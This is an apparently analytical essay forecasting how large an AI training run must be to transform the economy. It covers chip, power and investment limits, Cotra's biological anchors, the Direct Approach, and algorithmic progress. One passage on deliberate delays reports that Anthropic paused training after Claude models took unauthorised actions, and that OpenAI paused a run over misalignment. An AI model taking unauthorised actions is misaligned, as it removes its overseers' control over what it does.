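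The larger obstacle is the cost of building the whole supply. Investment in AI chips and data centres was approaching $1 trillion a year in 2026, almost 1% of world output and about 3% of US GDP. The largest cloud companies have been increasing theirs by about 70% a year. If all AI investment grew at that rate until 2030, it would reach more than $8 trillion, about 8% of today's world output or a quarter of today's US GDP. Epoch AI concludes that once the leading developers have absorbed most of the existing supply, fourfold growth would require investment to more than double every year, which only an economy already growing much faster because of AI could afford.

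That conclusion is especially relevant here because an economy still growing at roughly its ordinary rate has to pay for the largest run before rapid growth begins. Once AI investment stops rising as a share of output, the largest run can grow only about as fast as chip improvements and economic growth combined allow, or by a factor of roughly 1.5 a year. Over ten years, that is a 70-fold increase, compared with a millionfold increase if runs grew fourfold each year.

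Training also competes for chips with inference, the work of running finished models. Epoch reports that the world's capacity for running AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks by themselves, grew 4.6-fold in a year, while 8-bit computing power grew 2.6-fold. Much of the difference comes from chips with better memory and connections, which are useful for inference. Developers can still train on chips they buy for inference, but a larger training run, unlike serving customers, earns nothing immediately.

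Safety measures use compute as well. In August 2026, OpenAI said that its expanded monitoring added roughly 20% to the compute used by the inference being monitored (Heath 2026, *Will Anthropic slow down?*). Outsiders know little about how companies divide their chips between these uses, but Anthropic has started to publish figures on this in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*.

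### Slower compute and slower progress

A slowdown in compute would probably also delay the AI systems that might cause rapid growth. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, estimate the delay using the time horizon, a measure from the research organisation METR. A model's time horizon is the length of the software tasks it completes with a 50% success rate, measured by how long they take humans.

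In their model, the time horizon depends on training compute multiplied by the efficiency of algorithms, and better algorithms come from experiments, which also need compute. Both the time horizon and OpenAI's research compute grew at steady exponential rates up to 2025. From this they derive

growth rate of time horizon = c × growth rate of compute

where c is a constant. If compute growth halves, progress halves too. They tested part of this on the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, in which the models differ in size but share their training methods. Within each family, the logarithm of the time horizon rose roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of compute, though it flattened somewhat for the largest models. Whitfill and his co-authors don't consider two families decisive.

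They then used OpenAI's own spending forecasts, in which compute growth slows from about 2028. With that slowdown, AI that completes month-long tasks half the time arrives in 2033 instead of 2029. AI that completes them 80% of the time is delayed by seven years.

In the model, progress depends on compute alone, so slower compute growth delays a given ability without changing the amount of compute it requires. A forecaster who expects slower growth should therefore predict a later date for the capable system but keep the same FLOP estimate for it. The estimate for the largest run should fall only by some of the growth that would have occurred between that system's arrival and its economic effects.

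This assumes that compute limits research. Whitfill and colleagues exclude the possibility that AI researchers improve algorithms quickly on a fixed stock of chips. If they did, a much smaller run could reach the same ability.

### A national project

A government could also push the largest run above the trend. In *How big could an "AI Manhattan Project" get?*, Berg and Ho (2025) estimate that a US project could complete a run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP by the end of 2027, three years before the date in Epoch's feasibility study.

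Berg and Ho assume that spending matches the Apollo programme's peak of 0.8% of GDP, or about $244 billion a year, for three years. If 80% of the money goes to hardware and chips improve by 30% a year, a 100-day run in 8-bit arithmetic would reach 1.2 × 10²⁹ FLOP. A second calculation, based on Nvidia's sales, gives the project 27 million H100-equivalents. They put the result at about 3 × 10²⁹ FLOP, although the hardware formula gives 1.8 × 10²⁹ with 40% utilization.

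The chips would need 7.4 GW, more than New York City's average consumption. Companies already planned to install 8.8 GW of new gas-fired capacity in 2027. The government could direct that power to the project under the Defense Production Act, a law that lets it put its own orders first.

Private companies' AI investment has since far exceeded the project's budget, reaching the equivalent of about 3% of US GDP in 2026, nearly four times the Apollo share. If chip sales grew 2.5-fold that year, the world would have more than 50 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2026, about twice what the project needs. A government would mainly contribute the authority to combine chips owned by competing companies.

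Time is now the greater difficulty. A 100-day run that ends in December 2027 must start by September, and developers normally train a series of smaller models first to find problems. Berg and Ho acknowledge that such steps are hard to speed up, and that a war over Taiwan might prompt a national project while cutting off its supply of chips. They also stress that they aren't predicting a national project, but the possibility of one is a reason for an estimated range to include some chance of a run of 10²⁹ FLOP or more well before 2030.

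### Deliberate delay

Developers can also choose to wait, as the two leading companies did in 2026. OpenAI held back its largest reinforcement-learning run in August while it studied what its chief executive, Sam Altman, described to Heath as "various degrees of misalignment". It restarted the run on 28 August, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026). Anthropic paused some training after its Claude models took unauthorised actions, and gave its pretraining researchers security work, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). Fortune (2026) reported that more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter asking the US government to help build a mechanism that could slow development.

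Anthropic's postponement of its next pretraining run from November 2026 to January 2027 is the delay that bears most directly on the largest run. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, announced it in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that the delay is at least six weeks, that no particular incident caused it, and that Anthropic will extend it if safety work has not progressed enough by January. UA.News reports that smaller-scale research continues and will recover part of the lost time.

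Outsiders can't check the original schedule. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical commentary, points out that only Anthropic knew the November date and will decide when it is ready. But it also notes that the company's stock-market filing of 26 October described a postponement of more than a month. A false statement in the filing would carry legal risk, so some delay is probably real.

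A six-week delay has little effect on the estimate, lowering it by a factor of 1.2 at fivefold annual growth and 1.14 at threefold. These figures may overstate the loss, because Anthropic's stock of chips keeps growing during the delay and the postponed run can use more of them.

Rules that applied to every company could matter more. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) argues for laws that would slow development, though it rejects a complete stop as infeasible and undesirable. One proposal would make developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to build its successor. If each generation took a year and the wait delayed the next run by the full 60 to 90 days, growth would fall from 5x per year to between 3.6x and 4.0x. Developers could avoid much of that slowdown by doing other preparation during the wait.

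OpenAI's proposed limits on pretraining loss would act more directly, since a company at the limit would have to stop pretraining better models for a time. But the largest run might still grow. According to IT之家, Kaplan warns that restricting pretraining alone could push developers towards more reinforcement learning, and the compute for that counts towards the same total.

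## Estimating how much training compute would be enough

The requirement route needs an estimate of how large a training run must be to transform the economy. Chips, power and money determine how fast the largest run can grow, but they don't determine this threshold. Nobody has trained a transformative system, so researchers have had to estimate the threshold indirectly, starting either from the human brain or from how well language models predict text.

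### A lifetime, or all of evolution

The brain is the only proof so far that some finite amount of computation is enough for human abilities. In *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, Cotra (2020) used the brain to estimate how much compute it would take to train a transformative AI (TAI) model with 2020 algorithms. The brain has 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, the connections between neurons, and each passes a signal roughly 0.1 to 2 times a second, for a total of 10¹³ to 2 × 10¹⁵ signals a second. Cotra's central estimate is that the brain does the equivalent of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s.

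To turn a speed into a training requirement, she also had to decide what counts as the brain's training. She considered six answers, which she called anchors, and gave each a probability.

The lifetime anchor counts the computation in one person's development from birth to their most productive age, which takes about a billion seconds, or 32 years. At 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, that is 10²⁴ FLOP, only about three times what GPT-3 took. Cotra thought this was far too low for a machine, because existing models need much more experience than people do. GPT-3 was trained on the equivalent of about 3,000 years of text, and AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the strategy game StarCraft, played for the equivalent of 400,000 years. Babies are also born with evolved abilities, such as a rough grasp of faces and physical objects. She therefore raised the central figure to 10²⁷ FLOP.

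She then adjusted for the fact that no one had yet trained a transformative model. Training AlphaStar took about 10²³ FLOP and cost around $1 million. If a transformative model needed only that much, or a little more, some company would probably have trained one. She therefore set the probability of any requirement below 10²³ FLOP to zero and partly discounted values up to 10²⁷. This removed about 30% of the lifetime anchor's probability and moved its median to 10²⁸ FLOP. She gave the anchor a weight of 5%.

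The evolution anchor counts the computation in the brains of all the animals that lived while evolution was producing ours. Neurons appeared about 600 million years ago, or roughly 10¹⁶ seconds. For most of that time, the typical animal with neurons was tiny, so Cotra used nematodes, a group of small worms, as the average. With 10²¹ animals alive at any moment, each doing about 10⁴ FLOP/s, the total is

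10¹⁶ seconds × 10²¹ animals × 10⁴ FLOP/s = 10⁴¹ FLOP

Researchers could probably find intelligence with less compute than evolution used. The number of worms depends on how many the environment can feed, not on how many a search for intelligence needs, and survival is a noisy test of ability. But the estimate leaves out whatever came before neurons. Cotra treated these considerations as cancelling out, kept 10⁴¹ FLOP as the median and gave the evolution anchor a 10% weight.

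### From parameters to data to FLOP

Three of the anchors, which together have 65% of the weight, treat the transformative model as a very large version of an ordinary neural network. They assume a model that does 10¹⁶ FLOP per subjective second, ten times the brain's rate, because human designs tend to be less efficient than natural ones. Epoch AI explains a subjective second as the time a model takes to process what a person would process in one second. A language model processes three or four words in a subjective second, however fast its hardware is.

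The training requirement is then

training FLOP = F × H × K × P^α

F is the FLOP per subjective second and P is the number of parameters. K × P^α is the number of data points the model needs, with K and α estimated from existing models. H, the effective horizon length, is how much experience it takes to tell whether a small change has made the model better or worse. A model that predicts the next word gets feedback after every word, so H is about a second. For a task like running a company, useful feedback might take years.

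The medium-horizon anchor shows how the numbers combine. Ordinary networks do 1 to 100 FLOP per parameter each time they run, and a model working at human speed might run 0.1 to 10 times a second. Cotra settled on roughly 30 FLOP per parameter per second, so a model with F = 10¹⁶ has about 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters, close to the number of synapses in a brain. With her values of K = 1,700 and α = 0.8, it needs

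1,700 × (3 × 10¹⁴)^0.8 ≈ 6.5 × 10¹⁴ data points

or about two per parameter. The median horizon for this anchor is 8.8 hours, which is 3.2 × 10⁴ seconds. The total is

10¹⁶ × (3.2 × 10⁴) × (6.5 × 10¹⁴) ≈ 2 × 10³⁵ FLOP

That is about 660 billion subjective years of experience. Her published median is 3 × 10³⁴, about a seventh of the requirement calculated here. She combined wide probability distributions for the inputs instead of multiplying central values, so the two figures needn't match. Lowering α even slightly, from 0.8 to 0.75, would divide the requirement by five.

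The other two network anchors differ only in H. The short-horizon anchor covers 1 to 1,000 seconds and has a median requirement of 10³¹ FLOP. The long-horizon anchor covers about 12 days to 32 years and has a median of 10³⁸ FLOP. Cotra gave the short horizon a weight of 20%, the medium horizon 30%, and the long horizon 15%.

The genome anchor keeps the brain-sized F but bases the number of parameters on the human genome. Evolution searched over genomes, which contain instructions for growing a brain and are much smaller than a full description of one. The human genome holds about 750 megabytes, so this anchor assumes 7.5 × 10⁸ parameters. It also assumes a horizon of 1 to 32 years, since evolutionary feedback came about once a generation. The median estimate is 3 × 10³³ FLOP.

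Cotra doubted that researchers could soon design such a model, in which each parameter would take part in millions of operations a second. She also had some evidence against the idea. A mouse's genome is about the same size as ours. If genome size determined the cost of learning to learn, then training a model to pick up a new video game in an hour, with a tenth of a mouse brain's computing power, would have taken about

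10¹¹ FLOP per second × 3,600 seconds × (7.5 × 10⁸) ≈ 2.7 × 10²³ FLOP

At the prices she assumed, that would have cost less than $3 million, and nobody had managed it. She still gave the anchor a 10% weight, mainly because the genome might indicate how much of a model's training has to involve long horizons.

### Thirteen orders of magnitude

The final 10% is for the possibility that every anchor is too low. The table shows all the weights, with the medians in FLOP for 2020 algorithms.

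| Anchor | Median requirement | Weight | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 10²⁸ | 5% | 5% |
| Short-horizon network | 10³¹ | 20% | 25% |
| Genome | 3 × 10³³ | 10% | 35% |
| Medium-horizon network | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% | 65% |
| Long-horizon network | 10³⁸ | 15% | 80% |
| Evolution | 10⁴¹ | 10% | 90% |
| More than any anchor | none given | 10% | 100% |

The medians alone span thirteen orders of magnitude, and each one is the middle of a wide distribution. The probability that a run of x FLOP would be enough is the weighted sum of the probabilities under each anchor:

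P(requirement ≤ x) = Σ wᵢ × Pᵢ(requirement ≤ x)

As a simplification, suppose each anchor is a bell curve on a scale of orders of magnitude, with a standard deviation of two orders of magnitude. A run of 10³⁰ FLOP would then have an 11% chance of being enough, a run of just under 10³⁵ would have a 50% chance, and a run of 10⁴⁰ would have about an 80% chance. Cotra's own curves are less regular but give a qualitatively similar result.

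Cotra says she chose the weights by judgement. She regarded the long-horizon network as the natural default for a cautious person and put 80% on that anchor or one requiring less compute. She could see someone putting that figure closer to a third, but not much lower. That change would move the median by several orders of magnitude, and no measurement available in 2020 could have shown which figure was right.

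### The Direct Approach

In *Scaling transformative autoregressive models*, Barnett and Besiroglu (2023) wanted an estimate that experiments could improve. Their method, the Direct Approach, assumes that if an expert cannot tell a model's work from a human professional's, the model must be at least as competent as the professional. They calculate how much compute it would take to train such a model.

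The calculation starts from pretraining loss, which has two parts. The first is the entropy of the text, E, which is the floor that no model can get below. The second is the excess loss, written Δ below, which is the Kullback–Leibler divergence and measures how far the model's probabilities are from the true ones. *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models* (2023) points out that nobody can separate the two parts from a model's loss on a piece of text alone. Barnett and Besiroglu separate them using a scaling law, a loss curve fitted to many training runs.

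Next, imagine a judge who reads a text one token at a time to decide whether a person or the model wrote it. The judge starts at even odds. After each token, the judge divides the probability that a person would write it by the probability that the model would, and multiplies the odds in favor of a person by the result. If a person wrote the text, the logarithm of these odds rises by Δ per token on average.

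Suppose the judge stops at 90% confidence, when the odds reach 9 to 1 in either direction. The natural logarithm of 9 is about 2.2. A well-calibrated judge stops on the correct side nine times out of ten, so the average movement toward the correct answer is 0.9 × 2.2 − 0.1 × 2.2 ≈ 1.76. The judge therefore needs an average of k ≈ 1.76 / Δ tokens.

That is for a perfect judge who knows all the probabilities. A real expert misses most of the clues, so Barnett and Besiroglu multiply by a slowdown factor s:

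k ≈ 1.76 × s / Δ

They call k the model's k-performance. In their example, a chess model has a k-performance of 250 if a grandmaster needs 250 moves on average to tell its play from another grandmaster's. Most games end sooner, so the model probably plays at about grandmaster level. Halving the excess loss doubles k. The derivation assumes that the statistics of text stay the same from beginning to end, which the two researchers acknowledge is only an approximation.

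To work an example, we need a passage length and a slowdown. Staff at Epoch AI supplied guesses. Their averaged ranges, from the 15th to the 85th percentile, were about 3,100 to 142,000 tokens for the length and 10 to 290 for the slowdown. Values near the middle are k = 20,000 tokens, a long scientific paper, and s = 50. Then

Δ ≈ 1.76 × 50 / 20,000 = 0.0044

The scaling law comes from the Chinchilla study, which fitted the excess loss as 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28 for a model with N parameters and D training tokens. If the developer divides its compute C between the two in the best way, this becomes

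Δ ≈ 814 × (C/6)^(−0.154)

and solving for C gives

C ≈ 6 × (814 / 0.0044)^6.5 ≈ 10³⁵ FLOP

For comparison, training Chinchilla took about 6 × 10²³ FLOP, and its excess loss was about 0.24 by this formula. The same judge would have needed about 370 tokens, roughly the length of a short blog post, to identify its writing.

The exponent of 6.5 makes the compute estimate extremely sensitive to its inputs. Doubling the required passage length raises the estimate 90-fold. It varies by almost eleven orders of magnitude across the staff's range for the length alone, and by more than nine across their range for the slowdown. The scaling law adds further error, because the example extrapolates it eleven orders of magnitude past Chinchilla. If the exponent in the formula for Δ were 0.17 instead of 0.154, the requirement would be about 2,000 times lower. *Now this is forecasting*, a walk-through of the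 method, mentions that Epoch AI's team has since tried to replicate the Chinchilla law.

Barnett and Besiroglu's estimate is no narrower than Cotra's, which they criticise for spanning more than 20 orders of magnitude. They can claim, though, that their inputs could be measured. They propose showing volunteers a text one word at a time and paying them to decide quickly and accurately whether a model wrote it. Comparing the volunteers with a perfect judge would give the slowdown. They also suggest testing the whole method on noughts and crosses, chess and Go, where the compute needed is known.

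### Why it is an upper bound

A model can be competent without being indistinguishable from a person. The best Go programs, for example, beat every human but play in a recognisably different style. Training a model to imitate experts almost perfectly is therefore one way to get a competent system, and other ways may need much less compute. *Review of Epoch’s Scaling transformative autoregressive models* (2023) describes the result as a forecast of an upper bound, conditional on the scaling laws continuing to hold.

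In the worked example, a run of 10³⁵ FLOP would need about 5 × 10¹⁸ tokens by the Chinchilla law, which is 10,000 times all the distinct text on the indexed web. A developer with that much compute is unlikely to train a system this way and would look for a better use of it.

The bound is also less certain than it seems, because the slowdown factor makes passing the test weaker evidence of competence. With s = 50, a perfect judge could identify the model after 400 tokens, while the human expert needs 20,000. The expert is missing real differences, some of which may matter. For example, a reader could miss a subtle error in a proof, or a plausible but made-up result, that makes the paper worthless. Giving the judge more time and better tools reduces this problem, but it also lowers s, which raises the compute requirement.

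In *A proposed method for forecasting TAI*, Barnett applied the method by asking over what length of text Chinchilla could reason coherently. Someone who thinks it could manage a tweet but not a short blog post would choose a slowdown between 10 and 50, and could then estimate the training compute a model would need to write a scientific paper. This reasoning gave him a central range of 10³⁰ to 10³⁵ FLOP with 2022 algorithms, and about 10⁴⁰ as a hard upper limit. He thought the method would most likely be useless for forecasting, though still better than the alternatives. Epoch AI, which built an interactive forecast on it, also warns that the output doesn't represent its authors' overall view.

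The two ends of Barnett's range for required training compute are five orders of magnitude apart. A reader of the post entered both into Davidson's model of AI progress and got dates of 2029 and 2044.

### Do brains tell us anything about machines?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about the dangers of AI since the early 2000s, objected to the idea of biological anchors. He argued that brains and AI systems use computation differently, so knowing how much one needs is of little help in estimating how much the other needs. A bird and an airliner both fly, but nobody could have worked out an airliner's fuel consumption from how much a bird eats. He also expected a change of method too large to count as ordinary algorithmic progress, according to *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 retrospective.

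Cotra's framework allows for some difference, through the factor of ten between the brain and the model and through the wide distributions. As a rough check, she considered whether the models of 2020 were somewhat more capable than bees and much less capable than mice, as their computing power would suggest. She saw nothing that obviously contradicted this, but a language model has so little in common with a bee that it is hard to say what would have contradicted it.

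*"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines* by Karnofsky defends the method while agreeing with most of the specific criticisms. He argues that the anchors are useful for setting limits on when AI will arrive and were never meant to identify the date. If Yudkowsky is right that some quite different method will work, AI should arrive sooner than the anchors suggest, but they still show roughly how long it could take if nobody finds anything better.

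This works as a defence of the method, but it doesn't supply the number we need. The evolution anchor is a plausible upper limit because it requires so few assumptions about how clever researchers are, but it is so high that it rules out almost nothing. Even the 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP training run that may be feasible by 2030 is almost twelve orders of magnitude below it. The lower anchors would be useful limits, but they rely on the comparison that Yudkowsky disputes.

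*What Happened With Bio Anchors?* argues that Yudkowsky's prediction of a new method had not come true by 2026. It identifies one notable change since 2020, the arrival of reasoning models around 2024, but says this was too small to be what he meant. It attributes the late dates in Cotra's forecast mainly to her assumption that algorithms would improve slowly.

### The dispute over horizon length

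Cotra called the effective horizon length her biggest source of uncertainty. She thought anything from one second to several years was possible. That range spans eight orders of magnitude and carries over directly to the estimate of training FLOP.

Her argument for a long horizon starts from the premise that a transformative system would probably have to learn new skills on the job about as efficiently as a person does. The standard training algorithm is much less efficient than that and hadn't improved dramatically in decades, so the model would have to acquire a better way of learning during training. Evolution selected for this ability in animals over generations that each lasted months or years. Finding out which of two models learns better might take a similar length of experience.

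She also gave several reasons why the horizon could be shorter:

- People can judge a step without waiting for its final result, as a parent approves of homework long before it pays off.
- A long decision often consists of short pieces of reasoning that a model can learn separately.
- Some skills extend by themselves. A model that has really learned addition can add numbers longer than any it has practised on.
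- The long-term part of a task may be simple. OpenAI's program for the game Dota 2 played well with a horizon of about two minutes, although a game takes around twenty, because its tactics made up for a mediocre strategy.

Real training mixes horizons, and the average horizon depends heavily on the mixture. If just 1% of the data points need a year of experience each, the average is at least three and a half days. Cotra also tried a model in which a fraction q of the data has a one-second horizon, the same fraction of the remainder has a ten-second horizon, and so on up to a billion seconds. Lowering q from 0.8 to 0.2 raises the average from 15 minutes to 4.4 years and increases the compute requirement by a factor of about 150,000.

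Later systems provide some evidence here, but METR's time horizon, which describes the tasks a finished model can do, is different from Cotra's horizon, which is the amount of experience needed for one piece of feedback during training. Her short-horizon anchor predicts that training with quick feedback will eventually produce a model that can do long tasks. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* confuses the two horizons when it argues that the "seconds" anchor must be wrong because AI can already do most tasks that take people seconds and was in 2026 approaching tasks that take a day.

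Read that way, the evidence favours shorter horizons. Developers have trained language models mostly to predict the next token, with reinforcement learning on tasks that are short compared with a generation or a career. METR still estimated that an early version of Claude Mythos could do software tasks that take people at least 16 hours, which is as far as its tests can reliably measure. Skills learned from quick feedback have carried over to longer work better than the long-horizon argument implied. But software is a favourable case, because a program can often check the result at once. Learning to run an organisation or a research programme may require much slower feedback.

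### Is imitating text the right target?

The Direct Approach avoids horizons in Cotra's sense, but it depends on a loss that averages over every token. Most tokens in a scientific paper are easy to predict, and a few contain the discovery. A model could lower its average loss by getting better at the easy ones. A reader of *A proposed method for forecasting TAI* argued that if developers have already used all the scientific papers, further training will be on other text, which might keep lowering the overall loss without making the model any better at science. Barnett had acknowledged that the Chinchilla law came from internet text and might be a poor guide to scientific reasoning, and he wanted scaling laws for better data.

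Models can also become much more capable with almost no change in pretraining loss, as o1 and o3 did compared with GPT-4o. This is consistent with an upper bound, since it shows that models can become competent with less compute than better imitation would take. It also means the bound is probably far above the true requirement, and the method can't be used to estimate how far.

A paper is only a record of research, so a language model without a laboratory could imitate papers perfectly and still discover nothing about a new material. Barnett simplified a scientist's work to writing high-quality papers, arguing that nobody could reliably write genuine ones without doing the experiments. The difference between imitating papers and doing research matters a good deal for rapid growth, because much of what an economy produces is not text.

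### What the systems of 2026 imply

The anchors assume 2020 algorithms, so recent runs must be adjusted for later improvements before comparing them. If algorithms have improved threefold a year, as Epoch AI has assumed, Grok 4's 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in mid-2025 was equivalent to about 10²⁹ FLOP in mid-2020. A run of 2 × 10²⁷ FLOP in December 2026, the top of the plausible range, would be equivalent to about 2.5 × 10³⁰.

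Both figures are well above the lifetime anchor's median of 10²⁸, and rapid growth has not begun. This is strong evidence against the lower half of the anchor's range, but it isn't conclusive, because the economy could be slow to respond to a system that already exists. The evidence does not rule out the anchor's upper tail, but that tail gives much the same predictions as the short-horizon network.

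The short-horizon anchor has a median of 10³¹ FLOP, which is between 4 and 80 times the largest training run so far, measured in 2020 terms. If compute keeps growing fourfold a year and algorithmic efficiency threefold, developers will pass that median within about two years. If they reach 10³² or 10³³ FLOP without training anything transformative, the short-horizon anchor will look too low, as the lifetime anchor does now.

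At the other end, the evolution anchor assumes that training is about as inefficient as natural selection. At Cotra's rate of 10²⁵ FLOP a second, Grok 4's training equals 50 seconds of evolution, or a little over three hours after adjusting for better algorithms. Models trained on that scale write working software and answer expert questions, so for many skills training is far more efficient than evolution. The anchor could still be right about some ability that today's models lack, most obviously efficient learning. The compute needed would then depend on whether a system could transform the economy without that ability, by having so much knowledge from training that it seldom needs to learn anything new.

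These changes keep the simplified mixture's median within a factor of ten of its original value, 7 × 10³⁴ FLOP. Removing every requirement below 10²⁹ FLOP raises the median to about 2 × 10³⁵. Removing the evolution anchor and the final 10% as well lowers it to about 10³⁴. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* similarly reports that keeping only the brain-sized network with a horizon of hours to days barely changes the forecast date.

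Barnett's central range of 10³⁰ to 10³⁵ FLOP assumes 2022 algorithms and is equivalent to about 10³¹ to 10³⁶ FLOP with 2020 algorithms. The adjusted range covers Cotra's short-horizon, genome and medium-horizon anchors, to which she gave a combined weight of 60%. This overlap is only modest support, because both methods extrapolate from language models and depend on untested guesses. Still, 10³¹ to 10³⁶ FLOP is a reasonable working range for the requirement with 2020 algorithms. The lower half deserves more weight than Cotra gave it, because training with short feedback has produced more capable models than she expected and the Direct Approach is meant to overestimate the requirement.

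## Allowing for better algorithms

The working range of 10³¹ to 10³⁶ FLOP is for training a transformative system with 2020 algorithms, but developers will use newer ones. Researchers keep finding better model designs, training data and ways to adjust the parameters, so the same performance takes less computation each year. The run that reaches the threshold will therefore use fewer FLOP than the original estimate, possibly by several orders of magnitude.

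### Effective compute

Davidson (2023), in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, treats every improvement of this kind as if it were extra computation, which is the idea behind effective compute. In his illustration, one FLOP with 2025 software might be worth ten with 2020 software. If better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given performance by a factor a each year, then t years after a reference year

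effective compute = actual FLOP × aᵗ

In the thread by backslashN, for example, Vladimir Nesov guesses that Anthropic pretrained Fable 5.0 with 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and that methods which became available later in 2026 make training about 3 times as compute-efficient. If so, Anthropic could match Fable 5.0 with 10²⁶ FLOP. If it used 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP again, the new model would have an effective compute of 9 × 10²⁶ FLOP, measured relative to Fable 5.0's methods.

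Davidson uses "with 2020 algorithms" to describe a scenario in which the experts of 2020 are given the necessary compute and two to five years to experiment with it before they design the training run, so they wouldn't just be running old code on an enormous cluster. He also assumes that some finite amount of compute would have been enough for them.

Forecasters can either lower the requirement as algorithms improve and compare it with actual FLOP, or keep the requirement fixed and compare it with effective compute. Both methods give the same date. Comparing a lowered requirement with effective compute counts every improvement twice, an easy mistake when the two numbers come from different sources.

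### The crossing point

Suppose the largest run today is C and grows by a factor g each year, while the requirement today is R and shrinks by a factor a. They meet when

C × gᵗ = R / aᵗ

Solving for t gives the requirement route's formula for the number of years:

t = ln(R/C) / (ln g + ln a)

Putting this back into C × gᵗ gives the size of the largest run at that moment:

FLOP at the crossing = C × (R/C)^(ln g / (ln g + ln a))

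The exponent is the share of the gap, in orders of magnitude, that larger runs close. Better algorithms close the rest.

For example, suppose C = 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, the estimate for Grok 4 in July 2025, and R = 10³² with the algorithms of that month. The gap is a factor of 200,000. With g = 5 and a = 3, the exponent is 0.59 and the crossing comes after 4.5 years, in January 2030, at about 7 × 10²⁹ FLOP. By then the largest run has grown about 1,400-fold and algorithms have become about 140 times more efficient, which multiply to give the factor of 200,000. Counting the algorithmic gains twice would give 3.2 years and about 9 × 10²⁸ FLOP.

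If algorithms improve sixfold a year instead, the crossing comes after 3.6 years at about 1.6 × 10²⁹ FLOP. Faster algorithmic progress makes the crossing earlier and lowers the compute at that point, because the largest run has less time to grow before the requirement falls to its size. Faster growth in compute also makes the crossing earlier, but raises the compute at that point. If compute and algorithms each improve threefold a year (g = 3 and a = 3), the crossing comes after 5.6 years at about 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, which is later than with fivefold growth in compute but takes less than a third of the FLOP.

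An early date for transformative AI doesn't by itself imply a small or a large training run. A forecaster who expects it in 2029 because of huge data centres should give a much higher FLOP figure than one who expects it in 2029 because of better algorithms.

The exponent also reduces the effect of errors in R. With g = 5 and a = 3, a requirement ten times higher raises the FLOP at the crossing by a factor of only 3.9 and delays the crossing by about ten months. The working range for the requirement covers five orders of magnitude, but the resulting range for FLOP at the crossing covers about three orders of magnitude.

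The formula assumes that g stays constant, which is unlikely given the limits on chips, power and money. If g changes, the calculation has to proceed in stages. Suppose the largest run grows fivefold a year until mid-2028 and then only 2.5-fold a year, the recent growth rate of new AI computing capacity. By mid-2028 the largest run would reach 6 × 10²⁸ FLOP, and the requirement would have fallen to 4 × 10³⁰ FLOP. The two would meet in mid-2030, at about 4 × 10²⁹ FLOP. A pause in growth would have a similar effect. If Grok 4 was still the largest run in December 2026 and fivefold growth resumed then, the two would meet in late 2030, at about 3 × 10²⁹ FLOP.

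These examples keep a at 3 while compute growth slows, but algorithmic research needs compute for experiments. In the model by Whitfill and his co-authors, algorithmic progress slows in proportion to compute growth. If g fell from 5 to 3, a would fall from 3 to about 2.1. The crossing would still come at 7 × 10²⁹ FLOP, but after 6.6 years. Slower compute growth therefore lowers the FLOP estimate only if researchers can improve algorithms faster than this model predicts.

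### Converting an old requirement

The example takes R for mid-2025, but most published requirements are for earlier algorithms. Converting them uses the same factor a, applied to the years that have already passed:

R in 2025 = R in 2020 / a⁵

At threefold algorithmic progress a year, the compute requirement falls by a factor of 243 over the five years. So the 10³² FLOP in the example is equivalent to about 2.4 × 10³⁴ FLOP with 2020 algorithms, close to the median of Cotra's medium-horizon anchor. Barnett's central estimate was also 10³² FLOP, but with 2023 algorithms. By mid-2025 it would have fallen to around 10³¹ FLOP.

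Uncertainty about a therefore affects an old requirement twice, over the years before the starting date and over the years after it. If the requirement was 2.4 × 10³⁴ FLOP with 2020 algorithms and progress is sixfold a year throughout, the mid-2025 requirement is 3 × 10³⁰ FLOP, and the crossing comes in early 2028 at about 3 × 10²⁸ FLOP. This is less than a twentieth of the 7 × 10²⁹ FLOP that threefold progress gives from the same 2020 figure.

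### Measuring algorithmic progress

The simplest measurement compares two models that perform equally well. If the first used C₁ FLOP and the second matched it n years later with C₂, then

a = (C₁ / C₂)^(1/n)

If a model matches another's score 18 months later with a tenth of the compute, we can estimate that a is about 4.6. A twofold error in one of the compute figures would change the estimate to 2.9 or 7.4, so researchers prefer to fit a curve to many models.

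*Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) fitted a loss curve to more than 200 test results for language models published between 2012 and 2023. In this curve, a later publication date lowers the loss in the same way as a larger model or more data. The compute needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months, with a 95% interval of 5 to 14 months. That makes *a* about 3, with a range of 1.8 to 5.3, and the paper is the usual source of the threefold rate. Davidson's 2023 estimate was lower, with efficiency doubling about once a year.

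Ho's group studied text prediction using data that end before reasoning models appeared, so their estimate misses the gains from reinforcement learning. In December 2025, Epoch AI gave a higher estimate of about 6 times a year, with a range from 1 to 50. The low end would mean no progress, which is hard to believe, while the high end would mean that two years of research were worth 2,500 times as much compute.

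The highest estimate, 16 to 60, also dates from December 2025 and comes from a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI. It is for catch-up progress, the fall in the compute needed to match a level of performance that some model has already reached. A developer that is catching up knows that the goal is possible and roughly how others reached it. It can also train on the stronger model's outputs without counting the compute used to train that model. The first developer to reach a new level has none of these advantages, so catch-up progress probably overstates how fast the compute needed for a transformative system is falling.

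The table shows how much the choice matters, again with C = 5 × 10²⁶ and R = 10³² in July 2025.

| Yearly algorithmic gain, a | Crossing if compute grows 5× a year | Crossing if compute grows 3× a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.6 years, 10³² FLOP | 11.1 years, 10³² FLOP |
| 2 | 5.3 years, 2.5 × 10³⁰ | 6.8 years, 9 × 10²⁹ |
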